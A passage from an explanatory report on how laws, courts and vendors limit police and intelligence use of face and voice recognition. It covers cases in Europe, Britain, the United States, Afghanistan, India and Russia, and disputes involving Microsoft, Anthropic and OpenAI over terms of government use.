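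Even software that recognises callers by voice would probably fall outside the Act's ban on live identification in public places, since the Act defines a public place as a physical one. Searching a gallery for a matching voice would more likely count as a high-risk use, which carries duties from December 2027. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, so an intelligence agency could transcribe calls and match voices without having to comply with it.

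Older law on interception governs these cases. A 2002 EU directive requires member states to ban listening to, tapping or storing other people's calls without consent, unless legislation authorises it. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk, but only with safeguards at every stage, starting with approval by a body independent of the executive. It found that Britain's earlier system lacked that approval.

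The judges reasoned that the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting messages to searching them automatically, and then to having analysts read them. Transcription makes automatic searches of speech far more revealing.

In the United States, police generally need a judge's order under the Wiretap Act of 1968 to intercept conversations, and must keep interception of unrelated conversation to a minimum. An agent can stop listening when a suspect starts discussing a child's homework, but transcription software will record that too unless someone programs it to stop. The Act does not protect foreigners abroad from American intelligence agencies.

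### An airport and a protest march

Police at Prague's airport obeyed the ban on live face recognition even though the technology had helped them find wanted people. By the end of June 2025, it had led them to detain 155 people wanted for arrest or imprisonment, according to Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules*. That is about two a month since 2019. Police switched the system off in August 2025 because Czech law, following the AI Act, now required a judge's permission.

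The system's operator applied for permission that December, and the High Court in Prague granted it. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* calls this the first practical application of Article 5. The court gave weight to the cameras' placement at busy points, away from shops and rest areas. It also found that border checks and ordinary cameras could not identify people quickly enough. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) lists other conditions: the system must stay off the internet, staff must verify each match, and the permit can last up to 12 months.

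Article 5 requires permission for each use, and allows live searches only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual. The Prague permit lasts a year, which is a long time for one use, and covers everyone who walks past the cameras and everyone in the police's reference database. If other courts read the Act the same way, the case-by-case check will become something like an annual licence for a place.

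Campaigners drew attention to the problem before the courts did. Iuridicum Remedium, a Czech digital rights group, had criticised the airport system for years, and the country's data protection office agreed with it, according to *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*, from EDRi, the European network to which the group belongs. EDRi adds that Czech police still break the law in other processing of biometric data. But in *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition*, EDRi also credits European law with keeping face recognition from spreading beyond Czech airports. EDRi has campaigned for such laws and so has reason to credit them, though its criticism of the police elsewhere makes the praise more believable.

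Hungary became a test of how the Act applies when a government wants to identify protesters. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law aimed at Pride marches. eucrim's *Hungary* reports that people who attended a banned assembly risked a fine of up to €500, and that the law let police use face recognition on suspects in any petty offence. A European Commission spokesperson said the plan's legality would depend on whether police matched faces live or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

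More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway. According to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a European legal centre for civil society groups, observers spotted face recognition vans there and at the Pride march in Pécs, and prosecutors opened cases against organisers. Police announced that they would not fine the Budapest marchers, so no court examined what the vans had recorded. ECNL reports that the use of face recognition remained unchallenged a year later.

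Political change had more effect than the AI Act. After an election in 2026 brought in a new government, police accepted that year's Budapest Pride, although provisions that officials could use against marchers were still in force, as HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) noted. The EU's top court also ruled that Hungary's legislation breached data protection law, among other things, according to ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice*. In October parliament voted to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from the law, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026) reports that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw decisive gaps.

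### Britain after the South Wales judgment

In Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, Ed Bridges brought the leading case against South Wales Police with the support of the campaign group Liberty. The force's cameras had probably scanned him while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff in 2017, and again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He lost in the High Court, then won three of his five arguments in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

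Besides the missing guidance on watchlists and locations, the appeal judges found that the force's data protection assessment was defective and that the force had never properly checked the software for racial or sex bias. But they rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate to its benefits. They held that the effect on Bridges was negligible and did not carry more weight because many others were also affected, since this was "not a question of simple multiplication". That reasoning leaves little room for a claim based on many small losses of privacy.

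The judgment therefore required the police to write better rules. South Wales Police revised its policies and had its software tested before resuming regular use. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, issued national guidance in 2022. Scanning then grew far beyond what the court had considered. In the case before the court, South Wales Police had scanned perhaps 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned about 3.1 million in the year to September 2025.

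Accuracy improved greatly over the same period. When Cardiff hosted football's Champions League final in 2017, the South Wales system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. In the year to September 2025, the Met counted 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false, or about one false alert for every 315,000 faces scanned. The 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are few, and the Met considered them too few to show bias, but even if 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 80. The make-up of the watchlist may explain some of the imbalance. That would still be a harm, and raising the threshold would make it rarer but not eliminate it.

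A low rate of false alerts also does not show what a single one can involve. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, after a false alert. Thompson said they held him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identity documents.

Police argue that the arrests justify this. In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said policing would fail unless it could "keep pace with criminals through technology". The force's examples include a registered sex offender who later received a two-year prison sentence. But the results of three British deployments vary widely.

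| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | 3.1 million | 962 | About 3,300 |
| Met cameras on street furniture in Croydon, six-month pilot | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Rail police in London, trial reported in 2026 | Over 500,000 | 0 | None |

The Croydon figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail trial cost £320,000 and produced one false match and no direct arrests. At the Croydon rate, scanning as many people as the rail trial did would have led to more than 180 arrests. Software alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Where and when the police use the cameras, and whom they put on the watchlist, probably matter more.

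Even from the Croydon figure, we cannot tell how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, or how many were convicted. The Met could find out by randomly assigning deployment days among similar districts and comparing arrests and crime. Police have instead mostly reported totals, which are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people but not that they reduce crime.

Internal police rules have proved easy to reverse. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold for searches of the national mugshot database, after tests found far more wrong matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. After forces complained about losing leads, the chiefs lowered the threshold again.

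Ministers have begun to prepare a statute. The Home Office consulted the public between December 2025 and February 2026, and during that time announced that the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50. In June 2026 the Met said it would put fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year. The campaign group Big Brother Watch urged the force to wait until Parliament had legislated.

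CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Security* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face recognition, reported in November that the government wants live cameras used only to look for wanted criminals. The post notes that this limit restricts the watchlist but not the cameras, which must still scan everyone. Taken literally, the limit would also rule out searches for missing people, a use the AI Act protects.

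### City bans and New Orleans

San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition, in May 2019. Boston, Portland in Oregon, Minneapolis and others followed. The bans have reduced routine use, since these police departments do not buy the software or run their own searches. But a department can ask a neighbouring one that has no ban to run a search for it.

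*The Washington Post* found in 2024, partly from police records, that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban. None produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests had broken the city's ordinance, but the department faced no consequences. In Austin, Texas, officers had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force, and some appeared to help them. A ban is better drafted if it also forbids officers to use results from other agencies, but enforcing it still requires someone to check officers' emails for such requests.

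New Orleans had a more permissive rule and a larger breach. Its council banned face recognition in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 to let police search for a particular suspect in a violent crime. Detectives had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state centre and report each use to the council. Those reports listed few searches.

In May 2025 the *Post* revealed a second, much bigger system. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran more than 200 cameras with face recognition around the city. Since early 2023 it had been sending alerts to officers' phones when the system matched a face to its watchlist. The organisation claimed a part in at least 34 arrests, some for non-violent offences. The police had not included these uses in their reports to the council.

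Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, had suspended the automatic alerts in April, after an officer raised concerns and while the reporters were investigating. So the rule changed conduct after two years, because someone inside the department had read it and journalists were asking questions. The council then considered an ordinance that would have permitted live alerts.

Supporters of the cameras gained a good example that same month, when ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail. Project NOLA's cameras recognised two of them in the French Quarter, and police soon recaptured one. A judge applying Europe's Article 5 could probably have approved that search, since it had named targets and a clear emergency. The problem was that the alerts ran continuously, on a private group's watchlist, without the checks the council had written.

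American rules on what officers do after a match have a mixed record too. Many departments tell officers to treat a match as a lead and find other evidence. The *Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 of the 23 departments whose records were detailed enough to check had arrested people without doing so. Detroit's rule is stronger because a federal court can enforce it, whereas nobody outside a department can usually enforce its manual. Police there had wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a face search, and in a 2024 settlement of his lawsuit the city agreed not to arrest anyone on a face match alone and to audit its cases back to 2017.

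### Face matching on immigration officers' phones

City rules do not bind federal officers. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked emails, that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs, including those taken at the border, to find the person's name and immigration status. About 200 million images are available, so many that the app's designers must either require a very close match or search a smaller set.

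404 Media later obtained an internal document showing that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs, including those of American citizens, for 15 years. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago put the number of uses at more than 100,000. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told him that they treat a match as definitive and may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it.

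The main evidence of error comes from a court case over immigration arrests in Oregon, in which an officer testified that agents had scanned a detained woman twice and received two different names, neither of them hers. One case cannot establish an error rate, and the department has far better data if it records what happened after each scan. In early 2026, its inspector general opened an audit of how it handles biometric data.

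White House guidance from 2025 requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems and to assess risky ones before relying on them. The homeland security department's inventory disclosed that the app's vendor was NEC, which also supplied the South Wales police. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have not met even these minimal standards. The public can learn from an inventory that an app exists, but the inventory does not limit whom officers scan.

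The scheme has meanwhile grown. In June, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE plans to give a face recognition app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. In October, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) described work to link ICE's separate databases, with 12 AI applications already running.

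Linking data systems more widely makes it harder to limit what any one scan is used for. People who observe ICE operations have sued in Maine, and Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, uses the court records to trace how ICE's data on individuals can reach the systems that screen travellers at the border. Someone an officer records at a roadside could therefore face consequences at an airport. The leaks and lawsuits have revealed a good deal about the app, but there is little sign so far that they have reduced its use.

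### When the government that makes the rules runs the cameras

The Taliban police in Kabul invited BBC journalists into their control room. In February 2025 the BBC reported that the city of about six million people had 90,000 surveillance cameras, up from 850 before the Taliban took power in 2021. The software displayed each face with an estimated age range, the person's gender, and whether he had a beard or wore a mask.

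Police said the cameras had helped cut crime by 30% between 2023 and 2024, a figure the BBC could not verify. One resident said officials had demanded money from households to pay for the cameras and threatened to cut off water and power to those who refused. A police spokesman said the force respected privacy and that only authorised staff could see the footage.

This is a kind of rule on use, but no independent court or regulator can hold the police to it. The same authorities also restrict women's dress and movement by law, so a search for a woman travelling without a male guardian might be legal. A rule that forbids only unlawful use does not protect people from repression that the law permits.

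India's case shows how a benign use of face recognition can lead to a different one, even in a country with independent courts and a free, if pressured, press. Delhi's police acquired the technology after a High Court case about tracing missing children. In 2018 the police's lawyer told the court that it was no more than 2% accurate at that task. In December 2019 *The Indian Express* reported that police had filmed protests against a new citizenship law and used the software to screen the crowd at a rally for the prime minister.

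After deadly riots in Delhi in February 2020, the home minister told parliament that facial recognition software had identified more than 1,100 people, using photographs from driving licences and voter records. Police saw this as a way to find killers and arsonists, and some of the people identified may well have been. In 2022, in response to a request from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, the police said they counted a similarity of 80% as a positive match. A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, so the 80% threshold gives little indication of how many of the 1,100 were identified correctly.

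Indian law has done little to limit such searches. The government can exempt its own agencies from the 2023 data protection act on grounds that include public order. In Hyderabad, police stopped and photographed the activist S.Q. Masood in 2021. He asked the state's High Court to rule on the technology, and the court took up his petition in 2022. The cameras remain in use while the court considers the case.

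A clear court ruling on face recognition had no effect in Moscow. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later, and a court fined him. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that using face recognition against him, a peaceful protester, violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had already left the court's system and has ignored its judgments.

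### Searches that leave no record

Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition on him. Russian law did not require them to record its use, and the government neither confirmed nor denied it, so the judges inferred it from how quickly the police had found him. Most people in his position would not have reached a court.

Known cases of misuse come disproportionately from places with records laws, active journalists and judges who can demand documents. A tally of documented breaches would make New Orleans look worse than Kabul. If a country has no reported misuse, its police may be careful, or nobody there may be able to uncover misuse.

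European law will produce more records than most. Under Article 26, police must note each search of recorded footage in the case file and send regulators annual reports, which may leave out sensitive operational data. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs for at least six months. These logs will be more reliable than the New Orleans reports, which depended on officers to declare their own searches. The public will see less, because police systems go into a closed part of the EU database and the Commission publishes only combined figures on live searches.

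Automatic logs would also miss people who stayed at home because they expected cameras at a march. Researchers could survey them, but would learn only about those willing to tell a stranger that they are afraid of the police. Logs on official systems would also not record an officer who ran an open-weight face matcher on a personal laptop.

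## Case reports: vendors that set limits on use

A company that runs a recognition service on its own servers can turn a customer away without waiting for a law or a court. Vendors have done this to a few powerful customers, including an army's intelligence unit, and one vendor is fighting its own government over limits the vendor wrote into a contract. Detailed records of these disputes show how much a vendor can learn about its customers and how a government responds to terms it dislikes.

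### How a vendor licenses use

A vendor first has each customer accept terms that prohibit certain uses, and a breach gives the vendor grounds to end the contract. For sensitive features, the vendor may also vet customers by asking who they are and what they plan to do, then approve them only for that purpose. It can gate a feature by keeping it off for accounts that lack approval. Once a customer is using the service, the vendor can monitor the account and cut the customer off if it finds a breach.

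Monitoring is usually the weakest of these steps. A cloud company measures searches, storage and computing time for billing, but it does not normally look at the data. A gallery of gym members and a gallery of trade unionists can produce the same bill, and only someone who opened the files could tell them apart. Hospitals and banks pay for a promise that nobody at the vendor will open their files, and the same promise covers a police force that is watching dissidents.

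### Microsoft's face service

Microsoft refused some face recognition customers before it had a formal system for doing so. In April 2019 Reuters reported that the company had turned down a Californian police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the software would have led officers to hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than others. The company had also declined to put face recognition on cameras across a foreign capital, but it had supplied an American prison. In June 2020 it said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it, and Congress has passed no such law.

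In June 2022, Microsoft introduced an approval procedure for its facial recognition service. Any customer could still use the service to find a face in a picture or check whether the picture was blurred. A customer that wanted to verify or identify people had to apply, describe its purpose and wait for approval. Existing customers had a year to do the same. The purposes Microsoft accepts include signing in to an account, opening a door without touching it, and identifying missing people or victims of crime.

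At the same time, Microsoft withdrew the functions that guessed a person's emotions, gender, age, smile, hair and make-up. It explained that scientists do not agree on what emotions are and that inferences from faces may not hold across regions and groups of people. The EU's ban on emotion inference at work and in schools took effect more than two and a half years later.

Microsoft kept these functions for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its free app that describes a blind person's surroundings aloud. The app was designed to tell a blind woman, for example, that a man of about forty is standing in front of her and smiling, and to name him if she has already added his face to the app.

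The exception for Seeing AI is workable because Microsoft builds the app. A developer who buys access to an emotion detector can use it in job interviews, but a Seeing AI user only hears a description of the scene in front of her phone and cannot easily run it on ten thousand employees. The app does not check that its user is blind, so its safety depends on its limited functions. Other vendors could apply the same method to face matching by selling a door lock or an app instead of a general matching service. The drawback is that outside developers building rival apps for blind people on Microsoft's service lost functions that Microsoft kept for its own app.

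Microsoft relies largely on what approved customers wrote in their applications. It could check the size of a customer's gallery without opening any files, because galleries sit on its servers. A large gallery can hold up to a million people. If a firm approved to use face recognition to open the doors of a 200-person office enrolled 400,000 faces, Microsoft could see this in its account records. Microsoft appears to have published no figures on refusals, audits or cut-offs, so outsiders cannot tell whether it makes such checks. Customers it refuses can download an open face matcher instead.

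In 2019 NBC News reported that AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company in which Microsoft held a minority stake, was helping the Israeli military watch Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and it found that the software ran at border checkpoints but did not power a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank. In 2020 Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in face recognition companies, because a small shareholder can see and control too little of how a company's products are used. In 2025 it hired the same firm to investigate one of its own customers.

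### Unit 8200 and the stored calls

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, wrote that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and that Nadella supported a plan to give the unit a segregated area within Azure.

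Unit 8200 needed storage because, intelligence sources said, it lacked the infrastructure "to bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls" (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which *The Guardian* estimated to equal about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were calls averaging three minutes, that would be about five and a half months of recordings at the unit's reported target of a million calls an hour. The investigation also linked the recordings to detentions and lethal strikes, according to TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”* (2025).

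Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, after complaints from employees and the public. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud systems that other companies supplied.

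Microsoft brought in Covington to check the specific allegations in the August article. The lawyers and the company reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the unit's files. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources "had information we could not access".

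The two reviews reached different conclusions within five months, and at least some of the records that mattered in September probably existed in May. Microsoft's search succeeded after journalists told it the unit, country and kind of data to look for. What its staff knew remains in dispute. Microsoft denied knowing about the call data, but Hasnain's *‘A million calls an hour’* quotes a passage from the investigation that cites documents suggesting engineers understood the data would include audio files. According to the same passage, some employees in Israel appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve.

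The cut-off may not have interrupted the surveillance. Berger reports that military officials told Israeli newspapers the unit had expected the move and backed up its data, and that its operations had suffered no damage. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but Microsoft had announced its review on 15 August, which gave the unit about six weeks to prepare. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* acknowledges reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud company. Warning a customer and hearing its side is fair, but it also gives a customer with something to hide time to move its data.

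The same document sets out five changes:

- closer review of national security contracts before Microsoft signs them;
- a look at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries;
- periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change;
- clearer guidance to staff on acceptable use;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The review of clearances may matter most, because an employee with an Israeli clearance could know exactly what a military customer is doing and be legally unable to tell headquarters. None of the five changes would let Microsoft look inside a customer's storage, so the company would still depend on employees and journalists to discover a similar programme.

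Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft continues to supply the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes. A regulator may be able to investigate more thoroughly, since the recordings were in the EU. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection authority, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*.

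Berger, a legal researcher who once clerked at Israel's Supreme Court, argues that vendors have to act as a check because intelligence agencies do not restrain themselves and courts tend to defer to governments on security. But he also asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself and not only to hosting it, should worry about officers who use Word or Excel. And he warns that if vendors often cut off security agencies, the agencies will stop relying on foreign companies. The reported backup and planned move suggest that this has already begun.

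### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Microsoft's customer was a foreign military, whereas Anthropic tried to limit what its own government could do with its Claude models. An agency that had already transcribed millions of calls could use Claude to read the transcripts and compile a file on each speaker, even though Claude is not a dedicated face or speech recogniser.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic later built versions for them called Claude Gov. Their terms were looser than the public's. The agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some intelligence collection, but the terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

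In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. This account follows the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats the facts as undisputed.

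A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier whose products could expose government systems to spying or sabotage. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Congress passed one of the two laws involved with a Russian antivirus company and two Chinese telecommunications companies in mind.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model can combine such records for a whole population. Like automatic transcription, this removes a practical limit the law relied on, so a promise to act lawfully gives weak protection.

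The government's case concerned Anthropic's control over the military's use of Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its bans. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court the military feared "an operational veto" on lawful uses and also feared restrictions hidden in the software.

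The concern about a veto is valid whoever the vendor is. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a commander cannot wait for a supplier's approval during an operation.

Anthropic answered that it had no such power, because once Claude is running on a classified system, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its limits on use are contractual, and it has no technical means to enforce them. The government tests every new version before using it. Amodei had also confirmed that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned. The company argued in its brief that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet.

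### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | District court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system | "Any person" who manipulates a product, whatever the motive |
| Could Anthropic interfere? | Not with a model already in use | Yes, when it trains new versions |
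| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts disagree partly because they applied different laws. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the district court's reading of the narrower statute before it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

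The judges disagreed about what Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's software. Judge Rita Lin, in the district court, noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court majority, replied that the military will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Katsas is right that a vendor can train restrictions into a model, and testing cannot prove that a model has no hidden ones. But every vendor retrains its models, so the argument would justify excluding Anthropic only if the government had a particular reason to distrust it.

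The two judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The dispute began only when it rejected the contract term, according to his opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin relied on events around the designation. Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, that the two sides were "very close here", and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model. The sequence of events supports Katsas on what caused the break, but Lin's evidence is stronger on why the government went further than ending a contract, since Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with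 Anthropic.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, thought the law covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

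On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Until the court acts, the designation under the broader law stands. The other designation remains void unless the government wins an appeal, which Axios expected it to file (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

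### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. It has published only parts of the contract.

| | Anthropic's terms before the break | OpenAI's terms, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
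| General rule | Listed uses forbidden | "All lawful purposes" allowed |
| Surveillance at home | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Intelligence agencies | May analyse foreign intelligence | The Pentagon's own, such as the National Security Agency, need a new agreement |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons |
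| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's safeguards and its staff |

OpenAI's surveillance clause is broader in some ways. It is not limited to "mass" surveillance, and it covers data bought from brokers, which, judging by Amodei's argument, is the most likely gap in the law. OpenAI added this wording on 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

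But the clause forbids only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, according to the text in Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). If an analyst searches foreigners' calls and the results include Americans on the other end, the government can argue that it did not intend to watch them. The AI Incident Database quotes the same contract's permission for all lawful purposes, and a court might read the ban in light of it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's account misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) objects that the public has no proof the limits will hold.

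OpenAI's enforcement terms are harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic. OpenAI says it will deploy its models only through the cloud and that its own staff will be "in the loop". A vendor in that position could see and stop more than Anthropic says it could. If the fear was that a supplier might interfere with operations, the Pentagon seems to have accepted a larger risk from OpenAI than the one it rejected from Anthropic. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI had accepted that the law, not the vendor, sets the limits. That answer is coherent, but it makes the dispute more about authority than sabotage. OpenAI itself told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

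Both companies' surveillance limits protect Americans, but neither set of limits would stop the Pentagon from analysing a foreign population's calls. Microsoft's terms, by contrast, forbid mass surveillance of civilians anywhere.

### Use clauses in licences for downloaded models

Developers who release a model's weights can still attach conditions, though many do not. OpenAI released Whisper under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it for anything. Others restrict use in quite different ways:

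- InsightFace, a popular open face recognition project, allows only non-commercial research with its published models.
- Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use and espionage. It also forbids handling sensitive personal information without the rights and consents that the law requires.
- The Responsible AI Licences, which the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM adopted, forbid uses such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the restrictions too.

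InsightFace's condition allows research but not commercial use, so it does not separate helpful uses from repressive ones. A start-up that built an app for blind people would breach it, while a university laboratory studying how to recognise protesters might not. Meta's privacy clause has the weakness of any "lawful use" term, since a police force in a country that does not require consent can comply with it while searching every face in a crowd.

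The best-known breach involved Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an older Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said that the use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it could do little else because the researchers already had the weights. Days later Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use for American defence agencies and their contractors.

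No published court judgment appears to have enforced a clause of this kind against a harmful user. There is some legal basis for enforcement, because an American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a copyright owner can enforce the conditions of an open-source software licence. But lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, since a training program rather than a person produces them. A developer would also have to find the user, prove what the model was doing and sue in a court whose orders the user obeys, and a foreign police force could ignore the lawsuit without consequence.

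The greatest obstacle to enforcing limits on use is finding the user. When a model runs on the user's device, the developer has no bill to examine and no account to disable. A developer could write software that reports back, but anyone who has the weights can run them with different software. Even if reporting were possible, it would reveal to the developer what doctors dictate and what blind people photograph, destroying the main privacy benefit of running a model locally.

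Vendors of closed on-device products keep a little more control. They can issue licence keys that expire, or withhold updates and repairs. These measures work best against customers who need continuing support, such as a police force with thousands of cameras, but they don't help the vendor find out whose faces are in the gallery.

### Would a regulator's licence do better?

Regulators already restrict some recognition systems after the fact. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after its shops wrongly accused customers of theft. In 2022 Clearview AI settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private businesses in the United States. Such orders come too late for the people already harmed, so some lawmakers and researchers would prefer to require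 operators to get a licence first.

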